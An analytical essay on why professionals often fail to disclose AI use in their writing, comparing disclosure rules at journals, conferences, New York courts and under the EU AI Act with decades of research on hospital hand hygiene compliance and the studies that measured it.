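# Getting professionals to disclose AI-generated text: lessons from hand hygiene compliance

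## The duty to disclose AI use and the comparison with hand hygiene

AI disclosure means telling readers that an AI model helped to produce a text. Scientific journals, courts, bar associations, newsrooms and the European Union now require it of professionals in some form, but many still don't disclose. Hospitals have a similar but much older problem with hand hygiene. Nurses and doctors must clean their hands many times an hour, and they often skip it even though it takes less than a minute. Hospitals have spent decades testing ways to change this, some in controlled trials, and the results may help rule-writers get professionals to disclose AI use.

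### What counts as disclosure

A disclosure is a statement by the person responsible for a text that they used AI to produce it, and how. Kretschmer (2026) opens his essay *On AI Disclosures* with one. He says he used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to look for examples and legal precedents, recall words he knew only by their meaning, and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the prose himself. UC San Diego Health uses a shorter disclosure when software drafts replies to patients. According to *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review, each reply includes a line saying that part of it came from a machine and that a named physician reviewed and edited it.

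Such a reply is AI-generated text if the physician changes little, because a model produced most of the wording. Text is AI-assisted if a person wrote it but used AI to edit it, translate it or draft parts of it. Kretschmer's essay is arguably neither, but he disclosed anyway.

PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, requires authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the manuscript. If AI did analytical work, they must also supply the full prompt, the time and date of the query and the version of the tool. ICMJE (2026), the committee of medical editors whose recommendations many journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026. The EU's AI Act covers AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group notes in *AI Content Disclosure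 for HTML* that the Act makes an exception for text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, however, does not require disclosure. In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) agrees with its editor, although he requires his own students to disclose AI use.

Disclosure can also rest on a voluntary norm, which people follow out of conscience and concern for what their colleagues think. An enforced rule adds checks and consequences for breaking it. If a journal's policy says authors "must disclose" AI use but nobody checks, the norm is still voluntary in practice. Researchers at the University of Arizona draw a related distinction between leaving disclosure to the individual, making it mandatory, and working on the organisation's culture. Their results suggest that a mandate can motivate people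 to disclose if they expect a third party to expose them, for instance with an AI text detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text.

In the hospital literature, an opportunity is an occasion when the duty applies. The compliance rate is the share of opportunities on which people carry out the duty, as in WHO's *Hand Hygiene Technical Reference Manual* (2009). The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care adds in *Alcohol-based handrub* that cleaning one's hands when nothing calls for it does not count as compliance.

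Compliance with a disclosure rule should be measured against the number of manuscripts that required disclosure. Suppose a journal receives 200 manuscripts, 80 of which involved AI use covered by its rule, and 20 of those 80 include a disclosure. The compliance rate is 25%. An editor who divides 20 by 200 gets 10%, the share of all manuscripts that include a disclosure. She can count submissions and disclosures, but she has no direct way of counting the 80 manuscripts that required one.

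### How hospitals came to measure hand cleaning

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis took up a post in one of two maternity clinics at the Vienna General Hospital. In one clinic 16% of mothers died, mostly of puerperal fever, against 7% in the other. Doctors and students often came to deliveries straight from autopsies, and their hands still smelled after washing with soap. Semmelweis concluded that they were carrying "cadaverous particles" to the mothers and told them to scrub with chlorinated lime. Deaths in the worse clinic fell to 3%. Despite this large and visible benefit to patients, he never achieved a lasting change in his colleagues' behaviour. WHO (2009), which recounts the episode in its *Guidelines on Hand Hygiene in Health Care*, attributes this mainly to his imposing the solution without consulting them.

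The next big change was alcohol hand rub. It takes 20 to 30 seconds and the bottle can hang from the bed or sit in a pocket, whereas washing with soap takes 40 to 60 seconds and needs a sink. American guidelines made alcohol rub the standard of care in 2002. The time saved matters in intensive care. *The 5 moments for hand hygiene*, a critical article in the *British Journal of Nursing*, cites an estimate by Stahmeyer and colleagues that a literal reading of WHO's rules produces 218 to 271 opportunities for hand hygiene per intensive care patient per day, and that full compliance would take 58 to 70 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds each time. Washing with soap for the minimum 40 seconds at each of 271 opportunities would take about three hours.

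WHO launched a worldwide campaign in 2005, "Clean Care is Safer Care", on a model that Geneva's University Hospitals had developed. It has five components:

- system change, which means putting hand rub, or water, soap and towels, within reach of the bedside;
- training and education;
- observation of staff, with feedback of the results to them;
- reminders in the workplace;
- a safety climate, in which managers and staff visibly treat hand hygiene as a priority.

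A multimodal programme combines several such measures. At the Hôpital du Point G in Bamako, Mali, one of WHO's pilot sites, patient rooms had one sink for every 22 beds and no soap. A pharmacist learned to make the hand rub from local sugar cane alcohol and filled 3,700 pocket bottles. The Minister of Health chaired the launch, staff signed a giant bottle as a pledge, and trainers showed staff the results of the first survey. Compliance rose from 8.0% to 21.8% within six months of the launch. WHO reports that compliance at a children's hospital in Costa Rica rose from 25.2% to 52.2%. Neither pilot had a comparison group, so other factors may have caused some of the rise.

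To tell staff when the duty arises, WHO reduced a long list of clinical situations to the Five Moments for Hand Hygiene:

1. before touching a patient;
2. before a clean or aseptic procedure, such as an injection;
3. after a risk of exposure to body fluids;
4. after touching a patient;
5. after touching the patient's surroundings.

The scheme depends on an imaginary line around each patient that includes the bed rails, linen, tubing and monitors. A nurse who opens the door and then shakes the patient's hand crosses that line, so she must clean her hands between the two. If she goes straight from one patient to the next, a single cleaning covers both the fourth moment and the first. An observer can use the same scheme to tally compliance on a form. The scheme does not fit every hospital. In a crowded hospital in Chittagong, Bangladesh, where some wards had two patients to a bed, the project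 team used a simplified version with two moments instead.

Before any intervention, staff complied with hand hygiene an average of 38.7% of the time in studies from 1981 to 2008 compiled by WHO, with individual studies ranging from 5% to 89%. The average should be treated with some caution because researchers defined and observed compliance in very different ways. In one study of 2,834 opportunities for hand hygiene, compliance was 36% in intensive care, where staff faced about 22 opportunities per patient-hour, and 59% in paediatrics, where they faced about eight. Staff are also poor judges of their own compliance. In the Chittagong wards, which had almost no sinks, running water or soap, the project team set baseline compliance at zero, yet 83.5% of the staff who answered a survey put their own compliance above 50%.

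### The argument from comparison

The case for borrowing from hospitals needs four premises:

1. Rule-makers can state the duty so that people know when it arises.
2. People skip the duty for reasons that outside measures can change.
3. Someone can observe whether people comply.
4. The measures that changed hand hygiene would act on disclosure in the same way.

If all four premises hold, an institution that wants more disclosure has good reason to copy what worked in hospitals. But even a well-run trial showing that feedback makes nurses clean their hands more often cannot show that it makes lawyers or scientists disclose more often, which would take evidence about disclosure itself. Each premise also meets a difficulty that hospitals did not have, or had in a milder form.

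Unlike nurses, who can see a bed rail, writers have no visible boundary between ordinary software and AI. *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing* (Tofel, 2026) describes a Harvard professor who used AI to condense his own work for the *Financial Times*, against the newspaper's rules, which led to an editor's note on the article. Tofel points out that Microsoft Word has long flagged problems in people's sentences, and asks how using AI is different. The newspaper's rule restricted AI use, which is a stronger demand than disclosure, but a disclosure rule would need to draw the same line between AI and ordinary software.

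The reasons hospital staff give for not cleaning their hands include sore skin, supplies out of reach, forgetfulness, lack of time and ignorance of the guidelines. Hospitals can do something about most of these. According to a RheumNow report on new guidance from the medical journal *JAMA*, authors avoid disclosing AI use because they are unfamiliar with disclosure statements and fear that reviewers will mark them down. Training and a clear form should deal with the unfamiliarity. The fear is harder to remove because it may well be justified. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants in which people lost others' trust by admitting that they had used AI, an effect called the trust penalty. Nurses face no comparable penalty for cleaning their hands. Forgetfulness also doesn't seem to fully explain the gap between AI use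 and disclosure, since nearly half of adults would conceal their own use, while most want others to be open (The Next Web, *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*).

The comparison may be weakest on observation. An observer on a ward can see both when hands should be cleaned and whether they are, while a reader of a finished text sees at most a disclosure statement. Turner argues that a detector cannot reconstruct how an author worked, or establish whether someone asked a model for an argument and then wrote every sentence alone. He concludes that enforcement is impossible. His example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a detector might still identify text written entirely by a model, and an employer who supplies the AI tools may have records of their use. But much AI-assisted work resembles his example.

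Some of these premises matter more than others. If nobody can observe compliance, there is no basis for feedback or sanctions. A prompt in a submission form could still work, but it would be hard to prove that it had. If nobody can say when the duty to disclose arises, nobody can count the opportunities for disclosure, so the compliance rate has no meaning.

### Terms for reading the trials

Luangasanatip, Hongsuwan and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative efficacy of interventions to promote hand hygiene in hospital*, screened 3,639 studies and found 41 that met their quality standard. Six were randomised trials and 32 were interrupted time series. Most of the evidence therefore comes from designs without random assignment, and readers need to know which conclusions each design can support.

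Randomising individual nurses is awkward because colleagues on a ward share habits, posters and dispensers. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomise whole groups instead. If they give a feedback programme to 10 of 20 wards, and staff then comply on 50% of opportunities in those wards and 40% in the rest, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. But people on the same ward resemble one another, and Lee, Middleton and Mahar (2024), in *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, warn that standard methods then understate the uncertainty. The usual correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per ward and ρ is the correlation within a ward. With 50 observations per ward and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so 1,000 observations carry about as much information as 290 independent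 ones.

A stepped-wedge trial is a cluster trial in which every group eventually gets the programme, in random order. For example, four wards might all start at 40% compliance. By the third period, wards A and B have the programme and are at 54%, while C and D, still waiting, are at 44%. Ward A has gained 14 points, but the waiting wards have gained 4 without the programme, which leaves an effect of 10 points. Managers like this design because no group goes without the programme. Its weakness is that the programme always comes after the control period, so the analyst has to separate its effect from whatever else changed over time.

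Wards may also fail to carry out the intervention they are randomly assigned. In a three-year stepped-wedge trial by Fuller and colleagues, only 33 of 60 wards did so. Compliance rose by 13 to 18 percentage points in the intensive care units that carried out the intervention. The rise in intensive care was 7 to 9 points in an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every unit as assigned, whether or not it carried out the intervention. The lower figure is more useful to a manager deciding whether to buy the programme, since her own wards may not carry it out either.

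An interrupted time series does without random assignment. The researchers measure the same outcome repeatedly before and after a change, extend the earlier trend forward, and compare it with what happened. Suppose monthly compliance runs 30, 32 and 34%, a campaign begins, and the next three months bring 46, 48 and 50%. The averages before and after differ by 16 points. The old trend would have reached 36, 38 and 40% anyway, so the campaign accounts for 10. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, write the model as

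Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

where Y is the outcome, T is time and X switches from 0 to 1 when the change comes. With T starting at zero, the example has β₀ = 30, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 10 and β₃ = 0, because the slope stayed the same. The trend can also run the other way. In 12 of the 22 comparisons that Luangasanatip and colleagues re-analysed, compliance was falling beforehand, and a plain before-and-after comparison would tend to understate the benefit. What the design cannot exclude by itself is a second event in the same month, such as an outbreak that frightens everyone into washing.

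Many of these studies report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not, so a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads but odds of 1 to 1, as *What's the Risk* illustrates. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, and it always makes the difference between the groups look larger than the ratio of the plain percentages does. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* describes a malaria testing subsidy with an odds ratio of 2.7, although people who received it were only 1.45 times as likely to get tested.

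The same odds ratio can mean very different gains in percentage points, depending on the starting rate. The odds ratio was about 3.2 in both of WHO's pilots, but hand hygiene compliance rose 13.8 percentage points in Mali (from 8.0% to 21.8%) and 27 points in Costa Rica (from 25.2% to 52.2%). At a journal where only 1% of authors who used AI disclose it, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to about 3%.

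## What has to be disclosed, and when

The comparison with hospitals first assumes that rule-makers can make clear to people when they must disclose. At present, when disclosure is required depends heavily on the profession. Some computer science societies want authors to disclose any use of AI, EU law covers only published text that nobody has properly reviewed, and New York's state court system decided in 2026 not to require lawyers to disclose AI use.

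### Journals and conferences

Medical journals that follow the ICMJE recommendations ask authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, authors disclose help with writing in the acknowledgements. If they used AI to collect or analyse data or to make figures, they describe that in the methods section.

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found disclosure policies at 35. Of those 35 conferences, 29 borrow closely from the policy of one of four learned societies: the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

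ACM's policy is the most widely copied. It allows authors to create content with AI but requires them to disclose this fully in the paper, and its sample statement mentions text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations. Under this policy, authors who are unsure should disclose. ACL's disclosure rule depends on whether the AI produced new text or ideas. AAAI and IEEE ask authors to disclose any use but give little guidance on when or where. None of the four societies specifies what details a disclosure must contain, so an author who writes "we used ChatGPT" seems to comply as well as one who lists every task.

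### Courts and clients

Lawyers may owe disclosure to the court, the client or both. Some judges set their own rules for papers filed with them, and Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes several. Justice Peter Weinmann required parties to disclose any use of generative AI in a filing, name the program, identify which portion contained AI material and certify that it was accurate. Justice Grace Hanlon required disclosure if AI was used "to draft any filings", and a statement that the filer had verified every citation. A lawyer with cases before both judges would have needed a different statement for each, even if they had used AI in the same way.

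The state court system has since chosen a different approach. A new rule, Part 161, lets lawyers use AI in court papers without disclosing it, but they must review each paper and make sure that it contains no invented cases or statutes (New York Unified Court System, *Effective June 1, 2026*, 2026). Under the model rule, a lawyer who signs a paper certifies that this review took place (reproduced in Pospis Law, *New York Courts' New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The rule covers motions, briefs and pleadings but not evidence (Lee, *New York Judges Get Fresh Guidance on AI-Generated Errors in Court Papers*). The courts also issued a guide for attorneys in October 2026, and The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) reports that lawyers must document their checks. Individual judges can still adopt a rule on AI in court papers, so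 lawyers still have to look up each judge's requirements (New York State Bar Association, *Part 161, "Use of Artificial Intelligence"*).

Advice on disclosure to clients has been harder to interpret. In 2024, a task force of New York's state bar association published a report on AI. Legal Dive took it to mean that lawyers should not use AI without giving clients the chance to make an informed decision. Esquire Solutions' *New York's Legal Leaders Issue AI Ethics Guidelines*, however, described the report under the heading "No AI Disclosure Requirement" and contrasted New York with California and Florida, where bar groups directed lawyers to inform clients or get their consent. These two publications for lawyers read the same report in opposite ways, and busy lawyers probably could too.

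The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October 2026. Guideline 4A covers communication, disclosure and consent, and Guideline 8A covers candour, accuracy and court submissions. The glossary defines "material use". As Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* explains, the guidelines do not amend New York's rules of professional conduct, but they show firms how bar leaders expect existing duties to apply.

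The association also told lawyers not to bill clients for time that AI saved them, as Law360 reports in *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Clients who pay by the hour therefore have a reason to want disclosure that judges don't have. The Alabama State Bar cautioned lawyers to be open with clients about AI to avoid inflating their bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

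### Article 50(4) of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. At a newspaper, the deployer is normally the company, and a journalist working under its instructions is not a separate deployer.

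The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these terms, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Internal documents and professional correspondence therefore fall outside the rule. Matters of public interest include politics, health, justice, consumer safety and scientific developments that people may want to debate. The rule covers a weather institute's storm warning on social media and a listed company's report to investors, but not a fantasy novel or a consultant's advice to a client. The label should appear at the start of the text, where readers can see it without a special tool. Deployers must also label text they generated before 2 August but published on or after that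 date.

The exemption for text under human review and editorial responsibility also applies when an editor has exercised control over the text. The Commission requires the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The public should also be able to easily find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

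Much professional writing will qualify for this exemption. The Commission's examples include a newspaper article under the control of the editor-in-chief, an academic blog that a research centre has peer-reviewed internally, and a company's sustainability report that its compliance staff have reviewed. A publisher can comply by labelling a text or by reviewing it properly. Readers who see no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, an editor reviewed AI-generated text, or the publisher broke the law.

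The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A publishing group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a small publisher with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

### What researchers want to know and what authors disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer science researchers about when disclosure is necessary. The respondents rated 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). They rated each task under three conditions: no mention of human involvement, the author doing most of the work and checking the AI closely, and the AI doing most of the work and the author checking it loosely.

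The mean rating was 2.95, close to the middle of the scale. Ratings were 0.49 points higher when human involvement was low, and 0.44 lower when it was high, than when it was not mentioned. Tasks in research design scored highest and writing tasks lowest, but opinions varied widely, even about similar tasks. Proposing hypotheses scored 3.54 and identifying relevant literature 2.46, though both belong to the stage of generating ideas. The respondents were volunteers, and Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that a broader group might have weaker expectations.

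To compare these expectations with practice, the researchers used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to find and classify disclosures from two conferences. It found disclosures in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, and in 64% of the 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, for a total of 13,867 disclosures. These percentages are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the authors used AI. The table compares what the disclosures covered with the survey ratings.

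| Task | Need to disclose (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR disclosures | Share of EMNLP disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data sets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclose that they used AI to polish their text, which is among the uses their colleagues least need to know about. A typical disclosure therefore contains little of what researchers want to know. This doesn't prove that authors hide more important uses, because polishing is probably far more common than generating synthetic data and would dominate disclosures even if every author disclosed everything.

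The wording of the disclosures also doesn't match what researchers want. In the survey, 71% of researchers wanted authors to take responsibility for the content, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures. Nearly half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail that researchers considered least necessary. Fewer than half of the researchers wanted to know which model the authors used.

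Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same three-paragraph disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. The AI text detector Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. The statement contains every detail that most researchers wanted, including a declaration of responsibility, but it is unlikely to describe accurately how 95 different groups used AI. A journal that checks only whether a disclosure is present and complete would accept it.

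They propose sorting tasks by their survey rating. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5, recommended for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional for the rest. Only three tasks would require disclosure: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. This would give authors a much clearer rule than "any use". But drafting parts of a paper scored just under 3, so disclosure would only be recommended even if AI wrote most of the text. Adding the 0.49 points for low human involvement would bring the score to about 3.4, still below the threshold. The system may suit scientists, who care more about where the results came from than who worded them, but it would suit a newspaper less well if its readers want to know who wrote the article.

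### What readers and writers consider necessary

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, tested which features of AI use make disclosure seem necessary. They recruited 823 adults in the United States and analysed the answers of 727, after excluding people who did not finish, failed attention checks, submitted twice or looked like bots. Each participant read a description of a hypothetical situation and answered yes or no. Participants imagined themselves as either the reader or the writer of a text. The description always made clear that nobody had explicitly forbidden AI. The researchers varied the purpose of the text, which was to evaluate the writer, to teach or to entertain, and four features of how the writer used AI:

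- replaceability, or whether the writer could have produced something comparable without AI;
- effort, or how much work the writer put in;
- intention, or whether the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it;
- directness, or how much of the AI's output went into the final text with little or no editing.

Directness multiplied the odds that a reader considered disclosure necessary by about 2.6. The odds roughly halved if the writer could have managed without AI, and fell by about 70% if the writer had steered the AI closely. The writer's effort made no detectable difference, although Fang and colleagues had expected people to demand disclosure from writers who put in little work. The purpose of the text had no clear effect either, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

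Writers were much less likely than readers to consider disclosure necessary, with odds about 80% lower when all four features were low. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may give themselves too much credit for what they produce with AI. High intention, meaning that the writer steered the AI closely, made readers less likely to want disclosure but, if anything, made writers slightly more likely to consider it necessary. In the fitted model, the gap between the two groups almost disappears when intention is high and the other three features are low. Readers and writers therefore disagree most when the writer lets the AI lead, which is also when readers most want disclosure.

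These were judgements about imaginary texts, and people may act differently with their own work. Still, the results suggest that a rule should not let writers decide whether AI's contribution was important enough to disclose. They also suggest directness as a possible criterion, since a writer who keeps the AI's output can compare it with the final text. Replaceability would be harder to use. A bilingual scientist could translate her own paper without AI, while a colleague who writes no English could not, so only one of them would have to disclose the same translation.

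### Hard cases

Many everyday uses of AI fall near the boundaries of these rules. Suppose a scientist asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a finished paper. AAAI and IEEE want authors to disclose any use, so she should mention it. ACL's policy probably doesn't require her to, because the chatbot added no substantial new text or ideas. ACM's rule applies to creating content, which arguably excludes corrections, but ACM advises authors to disclose when in doubt. The European Commission treats grammar correction as standard editing when interpreting a different duty, which requires AI companies to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. The distinction between editing and creating content seems relevant to published text as well.

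Translation is a harder case because the model chooses almost every word while the ideas remain the author's. AAAI's policy would again require disclosure. ACL's criterion gives no clear answer, since the ideas are old but the English text is new. The Commission's guidelines exempt translations from machine-readable marking. But in one of their examples, a translated article needs no label because a human has reviewed the translation, which implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest does need one. The survey respondents gave translation a fairly high rating of 3.31, perhaps because it can introduce subtle errors. Disclosing it may reveal to reviewers that the author is not a native English speaker, and Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such disclosures during peer review.

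Suppose a lawyer asks AI for an outline of a brief and then writes every sentence himself. Justice Weinmann's rule arguably applied, because it covered any use in a filing, but the lawyer would have struggled to identify which portion contained AI material. Under Justice Hanlon's rule, he would have had to decide whether outlining is part of drafting. Part 161 does not require disclosure, but he still has to check the brief if he used AI to prepare it. Researchers rated suggesting a structure as one of the tasks least in need of disclosure. But an outline can contain the main argument, and Mohapatra and Pruthi's proposal would make disclosure mandatory if a scientist's outline included a new hypothesis.

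Writers sometimes use AI without noticing, for example when they accept a word processor's suggested ending to a sentence out of habit. The New York City Bar considered such tools in a 2024 opinion on generative AI. According to Ezel, a legal software company, it did not suggest that lawyers must tell clients about auto-complete and grammar functions in Microsoft Word, or about AI in search engines and the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. AAAI and IEEE, by contrast, want authors to disclose any use of generative AI. An author who does not realise that her auto-complete runs on a language model could break that rule and, in good faith, tick a box falsely stating that she used no AI.

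The last case is a journalist who has AI draft an article and then replaces every sentence. Article 50(4) probably requires no label, because it is doubtful that the final text is still AI-generated. Even if it is, the exemption applies if an editor checks the substance and the newspaper takes responsibility. A scientist who did the same would have to disclose it under AAAI's policy, because she used AI. ACM's policy is less clear, since no AI-created content remains in the paper. According to the experiment's findings, the low directness makes disclosure seem less necessary, but if the writer could not have produced the article without the draft, the low replaceability makes it seem more necessary.

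### How the rules compare with the Five Moments

Under WHO's Five Moments, a nurse should clean her hands at specific points, such as before touching a patient. She doesn't have to decide whether the touch will be substantial. But disclosure rules often depend on judgements of degree, such as whether a text is new or a change is substantive, so two honest authors can use AI in the same way and disagree about whether they have to disclose it.

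The timing also differs, because a nurse cleans her hands immediately before or after the contact that requires it, while an author typically discloses AI use when she submits the paper, which may be months after she used AI to clean a data set. By then she has to remember what she did, and the rule may have changed.

A list of tasks comes closest to the Five Moments. Most authors can answer "Did you use AI to translate any part of this text?", but they would have to interpret the rule before answering "Did you make material use of AI?" The first premise therefore holds for some uses of AI, but most current rules do not take advantage of this. Even a good list would leave difficult cases, such as the built-in assistant, which an institution would have to settle one by one, as the New York City Bar did with Word.

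One objection is that a precise list soon becomes outdated. In 2023 rule-makers were mainly concerned with chatbots that wrote passages of text. AI agents can now search the literature, run experiments and write up the results as a single job, so an author may not know which tasks the agent carried out. Lists of exempt products are likely to become outdated even faster, because a company can add a drafting tool to a word processor that previously only corrected spelling.

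Tasks change more slowly than products, though, and translation is the same task whichever model does it. Institutions can also revise their categories. Mohapatra and Pruthi encourage conferences to repeat their survey and use the new ratings, the New York State Bar Association's guidelines recommend periodic updates, and the Commission has promised to review its own guidelines as technology and practice develop. Computer science societies have done little revision so far. Since early 2023, each has changed its disclosure policy only one to four times, and the changes were minor. But if a journal changed its list every few months, authors would have to keep learning new categories, and the journal could no longer tell whether disclosure had risen because of better compliance or a broader rule. Revising the list once a year, on a fixed date, would be a reasonable compromise.

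## How often AI use is disclosed

In most places researchers have looked, few authors disclose AI use. Studies of scientific and medical journals usually find disclosures in between 0.1% and 6% of papers, while surveys and AI text detectors suggest that far more authors use AI. The share of required disclosures that are missing is harder to measure. Researchers can count disclosures, but to calculate a compliance rate they also need to know which authors used AI, whether a disclosure rule covered that use, and whether the rule was already in force. Studies so far have established only one or two of these at most.

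### The largest count

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) is the largest count, covering 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Almost all of these policies required disclosure, while 27 journals banned AI and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

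He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards. Software picked out passages that mentioned AI, and a language model classified each one as describing help with writing or the use of AI in an experiment. Only 76 papers, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI to help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in the first three months of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025.

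To estimate how much AI authors actually used, He and Bu borrowed a method from Liang et al. (2025), who had estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers. The method estimates the share of AI text in a large group of papers without judging any single paper. It relies on the fact that language models favour certain words. Suppose "intricate" accounts for 1 in every 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 9 in every 1,000 in AI-generated ones, and that it accounts for 3 in every 1,000 in this year's abstracts. If α is the share of AI text, then

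3 = 1 × (1 − α) + 9 × α

and α is 0.25, or 25%. The real method uses all the adjectives at once and picks the value of α that makes their observed frequencies most likely. He and Bu checked their results against two other measures of word frequency, which agreed closely with the main estimate (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98), and against the online detector ZeroGPT, which agreed less well (0.66).

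In the first quarter of 2025, the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies a share of roughly 17%. He and Bu describe this as 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, but their method estimates the share of text, not the number of papers. A 17% share could mean that 17% of authors had AI write their whole abstract, or that many more had it rewrite a few sentences. In the second case, the ratio of users to disclosures would be higher than 40 to 1.

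Other limits of the study, by contrast, could make authors seem less compliant than they are. The method cannot distinguish sentences AI drafted from those it only polished, and some publishers don't require authors to disclose light editing. An author who used AI to fix her grammar could therefore raise the estimate without breaking any rule. He and Bu also report only the disclosures they found in the methods and acknowledgements, although they mention author statements at one point. In their survey of journal policies, the second most common place for a disclosure was a section just before the references. A few journals ask for it in the cover letter or submission system, where no search of published papers would find it.

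AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu conclude that the policies have largely failed to restrain AI use, but there is little reason to expect a disclosure rule to slow adoption, since it permits AI. The policies' effect on disclosure is more relevant. Journals with a policy made up 70% of the journals and published two-thirds of the 76 disclosures. This hints that the policies made little difference to disclosure, but 76 is a small number, and journals with policies may not have published 70% of the papers in the search. He and Bu also did not know when each policy began, so they count a journal that introduced one in late 2024 as having had it in 2023.

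Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that there is no objectively correct way to do this kind of analysis. But Glynn thought that using several methods, as He and Bu did, was better than some approaches.

### Where authors put the statement

*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found a much higher rate in engineering. Cokyasar searched a random sample of 12,866 full texts, including subscription articles but excluding reference lists, and then read each document the search flagged. In 2024, 1.1% of articles disclosed AI help with writing, and in 2025, 3.7% did. The 2025 rate is almost nine times He and Bu's figure for early 2025.

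About four in five of these disclosures came from the publisher Elsevier, which asks authors to include a separate declaration on generative AI. In 2025, 7.0% of Elsevier's articles had a disclosure, compared with 2.2% at MDPI and 1.4% at both IEEE and Wiley. The sample contained none from the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Cokyasar suggests that He and Bu found so few because they relied mostly on open-access copies and missed many Elsevier articles. This probably explains only part of the difference, because even without Elsevier, the engineering rate for 2025 was 1.3%, three times He and Bu's 0.43%. The rest may come from the wider search or from the later months of 2025.

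Other full-text counts have produced similar rates. According to *Lexical Diffusion*, 28 of 633 research articles in the journal *Ophthalmology Science* (4.4%) disclosed AI help with writing between January 2024 and May 2026. For *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026) read 2,046 empirical articles from the first half of 2025 and found statements about AI in 51 (2.5%). Nine journals had none, although most of the nine gave authors guidance on disclosure.

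Of the 51 statements, 12 are about software that transcribes interviews and at least four say the authors did not use AI. Only 28 mention editing and three mention drafting, so at most 1.5% of the articles disclosed AI help with the text itself.

### Journals that ask every author

Some publishers ask authors submitting a manuscript whether they used AI, so an author who did must disclose it or falsely deny it. BMJ Group made this question mandatory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined the answers for 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of its journals by November. Authors disclosed AI use for 1,431 manuscripts (5.7%), and 87% of those authors had used it to improve their writing.

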